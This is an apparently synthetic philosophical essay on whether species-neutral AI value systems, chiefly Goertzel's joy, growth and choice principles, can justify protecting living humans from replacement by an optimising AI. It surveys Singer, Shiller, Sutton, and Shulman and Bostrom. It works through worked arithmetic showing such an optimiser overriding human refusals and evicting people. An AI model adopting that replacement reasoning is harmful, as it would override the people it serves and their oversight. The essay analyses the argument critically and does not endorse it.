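# Can cosmopolitan values justify special protection for existing humans?

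## Value systems that name no species, and the clauses added to protect humans

Some ethical systems, and some proposed goals for advanced artificial intelligence, don't mention human beings. They rank possible futures by the happiness, freedom or complexity in them, and a given amount of happiness counts the same in a person, an animal or a machine. This becomes a problem when an agent far more powerful than humanity acts on such a system. Suppose an AI controls all the matter and energy in the solar system, and its only goal is to create as much happiness and as much new, complex structure as possible. One of the planets has about eight billion humans, who are happy some of the time, sleep about a third of the time, and need a great deal of land. The AI calculates that the same matter, rebuilt as minds of another design, would hold a thousand times as much happiness and structure. Although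 the AI has no hostility toward humans, its goal gives it no reason to spare them.

An agent of this kind, which always chooses the available outcome its values rank highest, is an *optimiser*. The AI plans *replacement*, which means ending existing beings, or letting them end, so that others who realise more value can take their place. Those others, artificial or biological, are the *successors*. Someone who likes the AI's values but not its plan can add a rule, for instance that humans may stay on Earth if they wish. A rule like this, which gives humans (or the humans now alive) a protection that the other values do not mention, is a *human clause*. The question is whether people who hold the abstract values have a reason to add one, or whether the clause only expresses its author's fondness for their own species.

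Values are *cosmopolitan* if they count any being's good in the same way, whatever its species, origin or material. In discussions of AI, the term often comes with the historical claim that people have repeatedly met strangers whose ways they found repugnant or baffling, and later learned that those strangers had good things of their own. Cosmopolitans conclude that an alien or artificial civilisation may be worth having even if nobody understands it yet.

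A cosmopolitan can still object to some of humanity's possible successors. A machine that turned the galaxy into paperclips, with nobody there to enjoy anything, would be a disaster by cosmopolitan standards too. Many researchers who fear such a machine hold broadly inclusive values, and they disagree with less worried colleagues largely about what the machines would do. Clauses that protect humans raise a different problem, which concerns successors whose lives really are richer than ours.

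Cosmopolitan values, however broad, are still somebody's values. Wishing an octopus well does not make the octopus wish anyone well, and a mind does not come to care about all sentient beings merely by becoming intelligent. Somebody has to instill that concern. So a cosmopolitan who also feels attached to humanity cannot settle the matter by saying that the broad values belong to the universe and the attachment belongs only to her. She holds both, and she can ask whether they are compatible.

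### Goertzel's family of principles

Ben Goertzel, an American researcher who helped establish artificial general intelligence (AGI, machine intelligence as broad as a human's) as a field, described a series of such value systems and what he expected to happen to humans under most of them. In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, Goertzel (2004) looked for values that could guide the universe after a "Transcension", his word for the point at which technology completely changes the nature of life and mind. These values had to be abstract enough to apply outside human society but definite enough to rule something out. He set aside every system that condemns the Transcension as such, and conceded that reason cannot choose among the rest, because ethical reasoning has to start from premises that were not themselves reached by reasoning.

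The simplest of these value systems, *Cosmic Hedonism*, aims only to maximize total happiness in the cosmos. Goertzel worries that the maximum might be a single wave of ecstasy in which mind, life and humanity no longer exist.

Goertzel therefore adds growth, an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe, so that a static universe of bliss no longer scores highest. *Joyous Growth* maximises happiness and growth together. He notes that an agent cannot always maximise both at once, so in practice it has to maximise a weighted average of the two, and different weights lead to different futures. Humans do not gain much from the change, though. They are far from maximally happy, and Goertzel says that in this and other ways they are "basically begging to be transcended". He thinks a universe run on Joyous Growth would not be all that likely to include the human race.

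Goertzel prefers a principle he calls *Voluntary Joyous Growth*, which includes a third term, choice, so the sum becomes aH + bG + cC. Sentient beings should be free to choose their own destiny, including unhappiness or stagnation. Goertzel says that superhuman AIs following this principle would respect each human's decision to remain human or not, and factor it into the equation, even if they calculated that joy and growth would be greatest if the mass and energy now devoted to humans were used for something else. He also thinks that valuing choice deters an agent from painlessly annihilating minds that perform poorly. But choice is only one of three variables, and he says explicitly that it is not an absolute commandment. When two wills conflict, the agent sides with the one whose choice leads to more happiness and growth overall. The principle does not favour extinguishing anyone without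 permission, but it allows a species to end itself if its members want to.

*Joyous Growth Biased Voluntarism* puts choice first. Goertzel developed it from an exchange with Rafal Smigrodzki, a fellow member of a futurist mailing list, who had proposed "Find rules that will be accepted" as the whole of ethics. Acceptance requires minds that can accept or reject, so Goertzel read the slogan as a demand to create or maintain a community of such minds and let them have their choices wherever possible. Joy and growth are used only to settle conflicts between those choices. Unlike Voluntary Joyous Growth, which adds the three values together, this system ranks choice above the other two, so no amount of joy elsewhere can outweigh a choice that conflicts with no one else's. Humans who wanted to stay human would be safe as long as their wish conflicted with no one else's, but Goertzel points out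 that such conflicts may be quite frequent in a finite universe.

He counts this security against the principle. He imagines every mind in the universe retiring to a private simulated world to play video games. Because no wills conflict, joy and growth never affect the outcome, and the minds can remain unhappy and stunted forever. Someone who wants firm protection for people who refuse to change will see the same example as evidence that the protection works.

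*Human Preservationism* explicitly names the human race. It treats the race's survival through the Transcension as paramount, and would forbid humans to become something else even if every one of them wanted to. Goertzel called the view perfectly consistent, but knew of no serious transhumanist who held it. Transhumanists favour using technology to go beyond human limits, and he describes them as a freedom-centred bunch.

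*Cautious Developmentalism* is a related but milder value system. Its principle is that if things are basically good, we should keep them that way and explore changes only very carefully. Goertzel imagines an AI guardian, a "Singularity Steward", that is a little cleverer than humans and has no drive to improve itself. It keeps human life roughly as it is while slow research goes on. The move to a Transcension would need the agreement of the Steward and of the vast majority of human beings, so humanity continues for as long as most people want it to. The arrangement involves worldwide surveillance and, in extreme cases, the Steward altering the brains of researchers who try to bring about the Transcension early.

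Goertzel himself recommends a hybrid of Voluntary Joyous Growth and Cautious Developmentalism. He says he feels immense affection for humanity and would never act against his own species. But he also writes that leaving the universe a legacy of voluntary joyous growth matters a lot more than whether the human race as such lasts for millions of years. A reader of an earlier draft proposed adding the preservation of what already exists as a value. Goertzel named this value Nostalgia and declined to make it a basic one.

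Goertzel also would not write a rule such as "Be nice to humans" into an AI's foundations, as Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed to do with a "Friendly AI" whose top goal was to benefit humans. Goertzel thought so concrete a rule was unlikely to survive in a system that keeps rewriting itself. He argued that abstract principles would last longer, especially "attractors", which are patterns that many different complex systems tend to fall into, and he believed that joy, growth and choice were attractors. This is a prediction about which rules will last and doesn't show that any rule is justified. Goertzel presented even the prediction as an intuition for later experiments to check. Twenty-two years later, in an interview that the podcaster Liron Shapira published as *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER* (2026), he still had no proof. He said he had a reasonably rigorous argument that a compassionate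 AGI with the right architecture would probably stay compassionate as it modified itself. He had found no argument that an AGI that starts out nasty would become compassionate, though he had tried to convince himself that it would.

Yudkowsky wanted to enshrine *humaneness* rather than humanity as it stands. By this he meant the compassion, curiosity and wish to be better that humans find in themselves, without the tribalism. This standard is drawn from human beings but does not reserve its benefits for them, so it does not in itself give humans special protection. Goertzel objected that a human consensus about what people wish they were would include things he thought harmful, such as belief in God.

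### What joy, growth and choice mean

How much these principles protect anyone depends on what the three words mean, and Goertzel has explained them differently over time. In 2004 he left happiness undefined, calling its definition a serious problem, and referred readers to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's book on free will for the meaning of choice.

*Joy, Growth and Choice*, a chapter of Goertzel's manifesto for a philosophy he named Cosmism, gives a fuller account. It defines growth as the creation of new patterns out of old ones, with some continuity. Old patterns expand and improve, and the new ones go beyond them, although some old patterns may have to give way. Joy is the feeling of increasing unity, togetherness and order. Choice, which is more complicated, requires individual minds with their own intentions, and he notes that a cosmos could have growth and joy without containing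 any individuals.

That remark should worry anyone who hopes to derive special protection for humans from his values, because protection requires someone to protect. If growth is a property of patterns across the universe, and joy can in principle occur without separate persons, then two of the three values could reach their maximum in a world with nobody in it. A cosmopolitan system should count the good of any being. Joyous Growth names no species, but it counts quantities that beings happen to have, and it does not clearly count their good. Only the remaining value, choice, ties the system to individuals.

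*Joy, Growth and Choice (revisited, hopefully clarified)*, a blog post Goertzel wrote in March 2011, two years or less after Cosmism gave choice this role, makes the definitions more abstract instead of building on that role. It defines growth as the change from present possibility into future actuality, and choice as the change from future possibility into present actuality, in which only some of the things that might happen do. For example, a seed holds many possible plants, and its interaction with its surroundings selects the one that grows. Human free will is a special case, choice that occurs within a self. Goertzel writes that joy "just is."

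On this version, the choice term protects humans less. The definition still mentions a choosing mind, but the plant has none in any ordinary sense, and the role of choice is to pare growth down into interesting structures. An optimiser that removed humanity from the possible futures would also be turning many possibilities into few. Goertzel does not draw that conclusion. He considers adding self to the list of values but decides against it, because a universe that already has selves would not give up something so useful for further growth. That may be a reason to expect selves of some kind to persist, but not any particular self.

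Goertzel does not seem to have revised the definitions since. Lifeboat Foundation's *The Path to Robust deAGI* (2026), the announcement of one of his talks, still uses the formula, promising an AGI that "advances joy, growth, and choice for all" without defining the words. No essay title listed on his Substack newsletter up to October 2025 announces a new account of them.

But his emphasis has shifted. In 2004 he left compassion off the list because he thought it followed from the other values. In the interview with Shapira, he wants compassion and benefit to others among an AGI's top-level goals from the start. He also expects superintelligences, if people build them properly, to care for "humans and other sentient beings", a phrase that includes humans as one group of sentient beings among others.

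Goertzel now regards two drives as basic to any living system: individuation, which is maintaining its boundaries and continuing to exist, and self-transcendence, which is growing into new forms. *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (2026) describes software with a closely similar pair of "overgoals", in which individuation strengthens the cautious settings and transcendence strengthens the exploratory ones. Neither drive includes a clause protecting humans, and an AI that tends to preserve itself may or may not preserve anyone else. Goertzel also said on a Future of Life Institute podcast that human value systems are self-contradictory and always changing, and that an AGI's could be more coherent but would also evolve.

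### Whom a clause protects

"Protect humans" can stand for at least three rules, and an optimiser that obeys one of them may break the others.

A *species clause* requires that humans continue to exist, with no end date. It does not protect any particular person, because an AI that killed everyone now alive and raised ten thousand new humans would comply with it. Human Preservationism is the strictest form of this clause, and it even works against the people it covers, since they may not leave.

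A *living-humans clause* covers the individuals who are alive when the rule takes effect. The valley would not satisfy this clause, but the AI could offer each of these people a long, comfortable life on condition that they have no children. The species would then die out without the AI breaking the clause. Protection lasts until the last person covered dies, which would take about a century, or much longer if somebody learns to stop ageing.

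An *existing-beings clause* protects, without naming humans, any being that already exists and has a certain feature, such as the capacity to suffer, plans for the future, or the ability to refuse. It covers humans as long as they have the feature, and may also cover whales and AIs. Once the successors exist, it covers them too, giving them the same standing against the next generation of successors. A clause based on the capacity to suffer covers newborn babies and cattle, while one based on the ability to refuse an offer excludes both and may cover some software. Voluntary Joyous Growth and Joyous Growth Biased Voluntarism each contain elements of such a clause, with the power of choice as the qualifying feature.

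Cautious Developmentalism preserves human life much as people live it today, but only until enough people agree to something else, so it does not fit neatly under any of these headings.

### Verdicts and tests

A clause protecting humans may follow from the abstract values it accompanies. In an earlier essay on the morality of AI, Goertzel (2002) distinguished basic values from the more specific rules that people derive from them. He thought that valuing human life is basic for humans, but that for an AGI whose basic value is life in general, it might be a derived rule, with about the same status that a rule on valuing cows has for us. A clause derived this way is not arbitrary, but it gives humans only the protection that the general value implies for creatures like them, and it changes if the facts used to derive it change.

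A clause may instead be *compatible but added*, meaning that it settles a matter the values leave open. Goertzel's defence of Human Preservationism has this form. He sees nothing inconsistent in wanting vastly superhuman minds to exist while placing an absolute premium on the persistence of the human. Someone who wants only those two things can have both, since the universe has room for them.

The clause may also *contradict* the values. Human Preservationism contradicts Voluntary Joyous Growth if everybody wants to leave humanity behind and doing so would increase joy and growth, because the choice term then favours what the clause forbids. The verdict on a clause therefore depends on the values it is paired with, and can change if they do.

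If an agent maximises a single sum, aH + bG, a clause added to protect humans can rarely change what the agent does without contradicting its values. The sum ranks every outcome against every other, so a clause that changes the agent's choice moves it to an outcome with a lower score, unless two outcomes tie for first place. A clause that changes nothing is redundant. For a clause to add something and still be compatible with the agent's values, those values must leave some outcomes tied or unranked.

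Authors can add an assumption to a derivation without noticing, so it helps to apply the same three tests to each clause.

The *naming test* is whether a defender can state the clause without naming humans. If she can, the clause at least has a form that cosmopolitan values could contain. If she cannot, it probably gives human interests more weight merely because they belong to humans, which is *speciesism*. Replacing "humans" with a description that merely picks out the same species, such as "featherless bipeds from the third planet", does not pass the test.

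In the *reversal test*, defenders of special protection for existing humans imagine humans as the newcomers instead of the residents. Goertzel wrote in 2002 that he would prefer the Earth not to fill up with AGIs that feel about humans as most humans feel about cows and sheep. In the reversed case, the residents are cattle, or some duller but intelligent species, and humans arrive with more joy and growth to offer and a better use for the land. Defenders who would still keep the residents in place have a principle about residents, but those who would clear the land have a preference for humans and should defend it as a preference.

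The *premise test* takes the most work. It involves writing out every step from the values to the clause and marking any premise that is neither a stated value nor a factual claim. For example, getting from "happiness is good" to "do not replace happy people with happier ones" requires another premise, perhaps that a loss to someone who exists can outweigh a larger gain to someone who would otherwise never exist. That premise may well be true, but it is not part of Cosmic Hedonism.

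Of the three tests, only the premise test distinguishes clauses that follow from the value system from clauses added to it. The naming and reversal tests help determine whether an added clause is arbitrary. A clause that depends on an extra premise can still pass both, and a cosmopolitan could then adopt it on behalf of anyone. A clause that fails the naming test may still be defensible if loyalty to one's own kind requires no impartial defence.

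The tests can be applied to one clause protecting humans in Goertzel's 2004 essay. Goertzel compares two Transcensions that support Voluntary Joyous Growth, the second of which also makes "every possible effort" to let all humans go on living on Earth as they do now, if they wish. He favours moving towards the second because fewer people would oppose it, which would give it a better chance of success. He doubts that anyone could guarantee this protection, which leaves lying about it, persuading people that the risk is worth taking, or going ahead against their will. He chooses persuasion because it is the only option that respects free choice.

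The promise names humans, but it could honestly be reworded as a promise not to dispossess anyone who is in a position to stop the project. The reworded promise also works when the roles are reversed, since any newcomer would be prudent to make the same offer to strong residents. It follows from Voluntary Joyous Growth without any new value, because opposition lowers the odds of success. It therefore protects people for as long as they can obstruct the project. After a Transcension, humans could presumably obstruct nothing, so the political reason for the promise would be gone and their claim to stay would depend on the weight c.

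## The argument that a consistent optimiser would replace humans

Goertzel expected that a universe run according to the values of joy and growth would probably contain no humans. His expectation can be stated as an argument with six premises.

1. *Equal weight.* A given amount of joy or growth counts the same whoever has it.
2. *Addition.* The value of an outcome is the sum of the goods of all the beings in it.
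3. *Possible beings.* The goods of beings who will exist only if the agent creates them count as much as the goods of beings who exist already.
4. *Promotion.* An agent should always bring about the most valuable outcome it can.
5. *Scarcity.* Matter, energy and land are limited, and successors cannot use what humans are using.
6. *Efficiency.* Successors would turn the same resources into more value than humans do.

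Scarcity and Efficiency are predictions, and the other four are moral claims. Promotion is more controversial than it looks. The optimiser only *promotes* values, which means bringing about as much of them as possible. One can also *honour* a value by respecting it in one's own conduct, even when that yields less of it overall. Someone who honours life, for example, may refuse to kill one person to save five.

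Take one unit of resources, say a stretch of farmland and the sunlight that falls on it. Ten humans live there and realise joy 6 and growth 4. The same unit could run a thousand successors, who would realise joy 600 and growth 400. An optimiser that follows Joyous Growth compares them by the weighted sum aH + bG:

- ten humans: 6a + 4b
- a thousand successors: 600a + 400b = 100(6a + 4b)

The successors score a hundred times as much as the ten humans for any positive weights on joy and growth, so nobody can save the humans by changing the weights.

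The optimiser also has no reason to leave humans a share of its resources. If v stands for 6a + 4b and humans keep a share x, the value per unit is xv + (1 − x)100v, or (100 − 99x)v. This is highest when x is zero, so any reserve for humans, however small, lowers the value. A painful transition doesn't change the result much either. If the figures are for one year, and the eviction causes enough misery to cancel fifty years of the value the ten humans realise, the successors make up the loss in about six months.

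Each successor has the same welfare as each human, with joy 0.6 and growth 0.4. Total welfare rises only because more successors can be supported, since each needs a hundredth of what a human needs. An optimiser that maximised average welfare instead of the total would rank the two populations equally.

Someone who accepts all six premises might still ask the optimiser to spare the ten because they are human. She cannot appeal to their joy or growth, since any one successor would have just as much, or to the fact that they already exist, since she has agreed that possible beings count equally. That leaves their species or the material they are made of, and Equal weight excludes both, so her exemption is speciesist by her own standards. This charge depends on her having accepted the other premises. Someone who would spare ten humans because they are already alive, and ten machines for the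 same reason, has rejected a premise and is not a speciesist.

### Where the premises come from

Most of the argument's moral premises come from *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874 by the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick. He held that, from the point of view of the universe, one individual's good matters no more than any other's, unless more good is likely to come about in one case than in the other. This exception applies to the successors. He also held that a rational being should aim at good in general, and that a population should ideally grow until its size multiplied by its average happiness is as large as possible. The last claim applies Addition to people who do not yet exist.

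Sidgwick could find no argument to show that someone who cares above all about their own happiness is irrational, and he left the conflict between self-interest and this impartial point of view unresolved. So a human who accepts his account of impartial good may still, on Sidgwick's view, have a reason to resist replacement.

The philosopher Peter Singer popularised the charge of speciesism in *Animal Liberation* (1975). His principle is equal consideration of interests. According to *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (2021), he regards enjoyment and the avoidance of suffering as the most important interests. His principle therefore sometimes puts an animal's interests before those of a severely cognitively impaired human, if the animal can enjoy and suffer more. It would do the same for a successor that can enjoy and suffer more than such a human.

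Most philosophers who want to keep a special place for humans try to avoid the charge by citing capacities that ordinary adults have, such as self-awareness or planning. But newborn babies lack these capacities, and it looks arbitrary to include babies because other members of their species have them. The chapter also describes the philosopher Jeff McMahan's case of a chimpanzee that acquires the mind of a ten-year-old child. Most people would want to treat it as they would treat the child, whatever its species. The same reasoning would cover a successor with the right capacities, so this defence ranks humans above ordinary chimpanzees but gives them no priority over such a successor.

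Singer also considered replacement in *Practical Ethics* (1979), where he asked whether painlessly killing a happy animal does any harm overall if an equally happy one takes its place. If only total happiness matters, it does not, and the animal is *replaceable*. Singer was willing to accept this for animals with no sense of their own future, but not for beings who see themselves as existing over time and want to go on living. In a later edition he compared creating a preference and then satisfying it to taking on a debt and paying it off. On this view, satisfying a new being's preferences does not make up for the frustrated wish of someone who has died.

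On this view, the thousand successors add no value, so the ten humans' wish to stay alive decides against replacing them. But the view also implies that an empty universe would be better than one full of minds that get nearly everything they want, because their few unsatisfied wishes count against it and their satisfied ones don't count in its favour. Singer did not believe this. He later adopted hedonistic utilitarianism, on which only pleasure and pain matter in themselves, so a wish to go on living has no weight of its own. Even if such a wish does protect a being from replacement, newborns lack that protection and any successor who makes plans has it.

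The American philosopher Robert Nozick used similar premises to attack utilitarianism. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) he imagined a *utility monster*, a being that gains enormously more from any sacrifice than the victims lose. A utilitarian seems obliged to sacrifice everyone to it. Nozick thought this conclusion plainly unacceptable, and rejected Promotion in favour of *side constraints*, which are limits on what anyone may do to a person, whatever good would come of it. A cosmopolitan who also finds the conclusion unacceptable has to say which premise she rejects.

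### More welfare, or higher status

Nozick's utility monster was a thought experiment, but Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argued that people might one day build something like it. They distinguished two kinds of being that the term "utility monster" can cover. A *super-beneficiary* is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources. A *super-patient* has superhuman moral status, so its interests count for more even when they are no stronger than a human's. Suppose a human and a machine have equally bad headaches and there is one painkiller. A super-patient would have the better claim to it because of its status, whereas a super-beneficiary would have the better claim only if the pill did it more good.

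"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" lists nine ways that digital minds could be super-beneficiaries, beings that get far more wellbeing than humans do from the same resources. One is that they may need little energy. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could keep ten digital minds running for a year, as in one of the paper's illustrations, it would support 120 times as much life. Digital minds may also think thousands of times faster than humans, and so fit many years of experience into one. And they may feel more intense pleasure. An animal that stays in a fire can lose all its chances of reproducing within moments, while no single meal improves those chances nearly as much, so evolution favoured pain that is stronger than pleasure. Engineers designing digital minds would not have that reason to make pain stronger.

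Some of the other routes depend more on the choice of welfare theory than on facts about machines. Suppose welfare consists of satisfied preferences. Shulman and Bostrom point out that someone could build a mind whose preference is that at least fourteen stars exist. It would be satisfied for ever using very few resources, so an optimiser with this theory should make as many such minds as it can. A cosmopolitan might reasonably reject the theory rather than let such minds replace humans.

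Claiming that one being's preferences are much stronger than another's raises a technical difficulty. In the standard theory of rational choice, multiplying an agent's utility function by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change the choices it describes, so u and 10u + 3 represent the same preferences. Two beings' choices therefore can't show that one wants something a hundred times as much as the other. Comparing the figures 6 and 600 requires a common scale for human and successor joy, which has to come from some further theory.

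Reproduction makes a group's claim larger without making any member's claim stronger. Shulman and Bostrom note that the philosopher Derek Parfit found it hard to imagine a life millions of times as much worth living as the best human life, but that it is not hard to imagine millions of lives. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Shulman and Bostrom's paper defines super-beneficiaries as individuals and then counts fast reproduction as a way of producing them.

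Each of the ten humans uses resources that would support a hundred successors. The human has the same amount at stake as any single successor, and loses only when the optimiser adds the hundred claims together. A utility monster would have more at stake than the human, so the human would lose even a one-to-one comparison. Someone who thinks that morality compares claims in pairs, without adding them up, can therefore object to replacing the humans with the thousand successors, but not to replacing them with a utility monster.

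Never creating such beings might avoid this problem, but once they exist, the argument no longer needs the premise about possible beings. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, in that situation, simple utilitarianism would require humans to transfer everything to the super-beneficiaries and, when humans are no longer useful, to perish. Views on which only existing beings have claims therefore protect humans much better from the creation of successors than from successors who already exist.

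Rejecting utilitarianism may not be enough to protect humans either. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a state that pays everybody a basic income and treats digital minds as citizens. The minds copy themselves until an equal payment falls below what a human needs to survive. If the state instead spends money wherever it does the most good, it buys a year of life for a digital mind rather than a day for a human. If votes are equal, the digital minds also control the tax system. All of this can happen without an optimiser, and to prevent it the state has to limit copying or favour humans over minds with at least equal standing. Shulman and Bostrom recommend a compromise that reserves a very small share of resources for humans, and a later section considers its drawbacks.

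The optimiser's argument doesn't need successors to have higher moral status than humans, but if they did, the case for replacing humans would be stronger. Equal weight would be false, because a super-patient's joy would count for more than the same joy in a human. People who want to protect humans often appeal to status themselves, so they need to know whether humans would still have the highest status. In the example, the ten humans would keep their land only if human joy and growth counted more than a hundred times as much as a successor's. If humans get that extra weight because of their intelligence, successors may get even more.

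Thomas Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, is sympathetic to the view that there could be "post-persons", beings with higher moral status than persons. Some philosophers deny this, holding that persons have full moral status and that nothing can have more. Douglas takes issue with the philosopher Nicholas Agar, who agrees that post-persons are possible but thinks it would be wrong to create them. Agar worries that it would become permissible to harm ordinary persons in more circumstances. Post-persons might be entitled to use them in lethal medical experiments, much as people now use monkeys, and Agar infers from what humans have done to monkeys that persons would end up worse off overall.

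Douglas replies that humans often mistreat monkeys, whereas Agar assumes that post-persons would always act as morality requires. Nobody knows how monkeys would fare under humans who always acted morally, since morality may require generous compensation. Douglas also argues that creating post-persons might be permissible even if persons lost out. He imagines a world with all the present animals but no persons, and a godlike observer who can add persons. They would live rich lives but make the animals' lives worse. It isn't clear that adding them would be wrong.

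This works as a reversal test, but it doesn't go far enough to support the optimiser, because Douglas's observer adds persons to a world and lets the animals stay. Many readers who accept that would object to removing the animals. According to *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status*, Agar later replied that justice gives priority to the worst off, who in a mixed world would be ordinary humans. This reply answers the charge of mere bias, but it protects humans only as long as they are the worst off.

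*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* concludes that there is no principled way to hold both that all persons are equal and that persons rank above animals. If this is right, anyone who defends humans against replacement by appealing to their rank above animals puts at risk the claim that humans are equal to one another.

*Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* presents an argument that uncertainty about status is also a reason to save post-humans over humans. A rescuer can save either a human or a far more intelligent post-human, and doesn't know whether the post-human has higher status. If it does, the rescuer must save it, and if the two are equal, either choice is fine, so saving the post-human cannot be wrong. The argument assumes that equal status leaves the choice completely open, which a rescuer would probably reject if the human were a friend.

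### Shiller's case for stepping aside

In *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, published in *Bioethics*, the philosopher Derek Shiller recommends human extinction. His argument relies only on what he calls the Future Beneficence Principle, the principle that people should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when they can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, even if this changes who will exist. It does not require anyone to be an optimiser.

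Shiller derives it from a principle that is hard to reject: nobody should benefit themselves to the far greater detriment of future generations. Suppose one generation profits from heating the climate. Under a different policy, different couples would have met, and the people who live in the hotter world would never have existed. As long as their lives are worth living, the policy has not made any of them worse off. Most people still think the policy wrong. Shiller reasons that they must therefore object to choosing a lower level of well-being over a higher one, and that they should then also favour choosing a higher level over a lower one. He adds that nearly every policy with distant effects does some harm, so if benefits didn't count as well, hardly any policy would be permissible.

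Shiller then assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds that resemble human minds in every morally relevant way, including consciousness, and that it will be comparatively easy to leave out ageing, cruelty and the other defects that evolution has given humans. Because resources are finite, he concludes that humanity should arrange its own extinction and leave the resources to artificial minds once their lives are significantly better than human ones and use resources more efficiently. He thinks it about as plausible that all animal life should be replaced too.

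He rules out force and suicide. Humanity could dwindle over several generations, and the last humans would have their artificial children for company. He leaves open whether anyone has an obligation to do this, and accepts that a right to reproductive autonomy may entitle people to have natural children. He claims only that dying out would be the good and decent thing for the species to do.

Some readers will prefer improving humans to replacing them. Shiller answers that human bodies and minds are hard to repair, and that even perfected humans would need a lot of food and space. Others value humanity for the diversity it adds. He thinks designers could produce more variety artificially with the same resources, and that anyone who remains unconvinced could keep a few small communities of humans. A species clause would permit this arrangement.

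His claim is weaker than the optimiser's because it applies only when the successors' lives would be significantly better than human lives. The thousand successors in the example have lives exactly as good as those of the ten humans, so his thesis gives no reason to replace the ten, though an optimiser would replace them.

The ban on force is less secure. Replacing people against their will would harm them greatly, but the Future Beneficence Principle requires weighing that harm against the benefit, and Shiller notes that the reasons for replacement grow stronger if the resulting utopia lasts for ever. One generation's loss could seem small compared with an endless benefit. The ban must therefore rest on something else, presumably a right to refuse, which he does not derive.

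The step from climate policy to extinction is also questionable, because there will be future people whatever happens to the climate, and the choice of policy affects how well they live. Shiller extends the argument with the ethicist Julian Savulescu's principle that parents should select the child they expect to have the best life. A couple choosing among possible children have already decided to have a child. Shiller asks them to regard building a machine as another way of having one, and says it is morally irrelevant that the machine is made of silicon. An impartial agent has to agree. Parents who feel that a machine would not be their child are relying on a tie to their own kind, which they would have to defend.

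Shiller accepts that people may read his argument as a refutation of its assumptions. They could deny that artificial minds are possible or knowable, or hold that we owe little to future generations. They could also identify something irreplaceable in humans. He considers naturalness as a candidate but dismisses it as ad hoc.

Other defenders of artificial successors rely on different premises. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues that creating them could make our lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would then continue after we die. This is a benefit to existing humans, and it gives them no reason to hasten their own replacement.

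Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, defended succession in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that digital intelligence or augmented humans will inevitably take over from people as they are now, because no single authority speaks for humanity, researchers will eventually understand how intelligence works and go beyond the human level, and the most intelligent beings will in time acquire the most resources and power. He thought people could choose to see these beings as their offspring and be proud of them. He also agreed that change should be voluntary and not imposed on people.

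Sutton's four steps are predictions, and none of them is about welfare, so even if all are true, they do not show that succession is good. Only the pride in his view concerns value, and someone may take pride in offspring without wanting to die to make room for them. Like Shiller, he wants the change to be voluntary, but an optimiser that promoted only joy and growth would have no reason to insist on that.

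### What depends on the facts

The argument for replacement works only if the successors have real welfare, and creating many artificial minds would not guarantee that. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) distinguishes the number of digital minds from their welfare significance, which depends on how future minds are constituted. They might have strong desires but few or no conscious experiences.

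If the thousand successors feel nothing, their joy falls from 600 to 0. Their growth stays at 400 if growth is only the creation of new patterns. They then score 400b and the humans score 6a + 4b, so the humans score higher only if a is more than 66 times b. An optimiser that gives joy and growth similar weights would replace ten happy people with a thousand successors that create patterns but feel nothing. A cosmopolitan should object to this, just as she would object to a galaxy full of paperclips.

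If only joy counts, doubt about whether the successors are conscious protects humans less than one might expect. Suppose there is a two per cent chance that they are. Replacing the humans at once yields an expected joy of 12 a year, twice the 6 that the humans realise, so an optimiser that could only replace them now or keep them would replace them. But it would do better to find out first whether the successors are conscious. If that takes a year, it gets 6 in the first year and an expected joy of nearly 18 a year afterwards, since it can keep the humans if the successors turn out to feel nothing. Humans are then safe until the investigation ends, but if it is impossible to find out, the optimiser has no reason to wait.

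Oderberg (2014), in *Could There Be A Superhuman Species?*, argues that an embodied, genuinely superhuman species is metaphysically impossible. Even if he is right, the example still works, because its successors are superior to humans only in costing less to run.

The argument also requires that keeping humans takes resources the optimiser could use. Abundant land does not by itself protect humans, because an optimiser that can use one more unit of land will want the land humans live on, however much it already has. Humans are safe if successors cannot use the land, or if evicting them would take more resources than the land would ever yield. They may also be safe if they do something for the successors that the successors cannot do themselves with fewer resources. Like any derived protection, these end when the facts they depend on change.

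The same argument would require replacing the thousand successors if someone designed a mind that realises joy 601 and growth 401 on the same unit. Shulman and Bostrom expect ordinary commerce to produce something similar, because an owner who deletes a digital mind can immediately run the newest edition on the same hardware. A successor that cared at all about its own future would have reason to ask which of the six premises is false.

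### Which premise each ground denies

Whether land is scarce and successors are efficient does not depend on any moral principle, so anyone who defends protecting humans on one of the proposed grounds has to reject one of the four moral premises. Choice is a partial exception among these grounds, because an optimiser can count it as one more good to add up without rejecting any premise.

| Proposed ground | Premise it denies | Why the ten humans may stay |
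|---|---|---|
| Choice and consent | Promotion, if a refusal is binding | They have refused to go |
| The claims of those who already exist | Possible beings | They would lose their lives, while successors who never exist lose nothing |
| The keeping of existing value | Addition | Something valuable that exists is not interchangeable with a larger amount of value elsewhere |
| Plurality of values | Addition | The values at stake do not combine into a single sum |
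| Rules between strong and weak | Promotion, applied case by case | An agent that may one day meet a stronger one has reason to follow a rule that spares the weak |
| Loyalty to one's kind | Equal weight | Humans may care more about other humans |

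## Whether valuing choice protects those who refuse

Goertzel relied on choice to make his values safer for people. He thought an agent that valued choice would be reluctant to dissolve "bad" minds and would want to help them grow instead, because valuing choice means valuing "individuals that decide" (*Joy, Growth and Choice*). The ten humans on their stretch of farmland are such individuals. Suppose they have decided to stay.

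### Choice as a third quantity

Let a being that runs its own life for a year add 1 to the total of choice, and let every refusal that the optimiser overrides take 1 away. The ten humans, left alone, realise 10. The thousand successors realise 1,000, less 10 for the humans whose refusals the optimiser overrode to make room for them. Voluntary Joyous Growth adds its three values together, so the two outcomes score:

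- ten humans: 6a + 4b + 10c
- a thousand successors: 600a + 400b + 990c

The successors still come out ahead for any positive weights. Trying to protect the humans by giving choice more weight makes the humans' position worse, because the successors are also individuals who make choices, and there are more of them. Each extra unit of weight on choice widens the successors' lead by 980.

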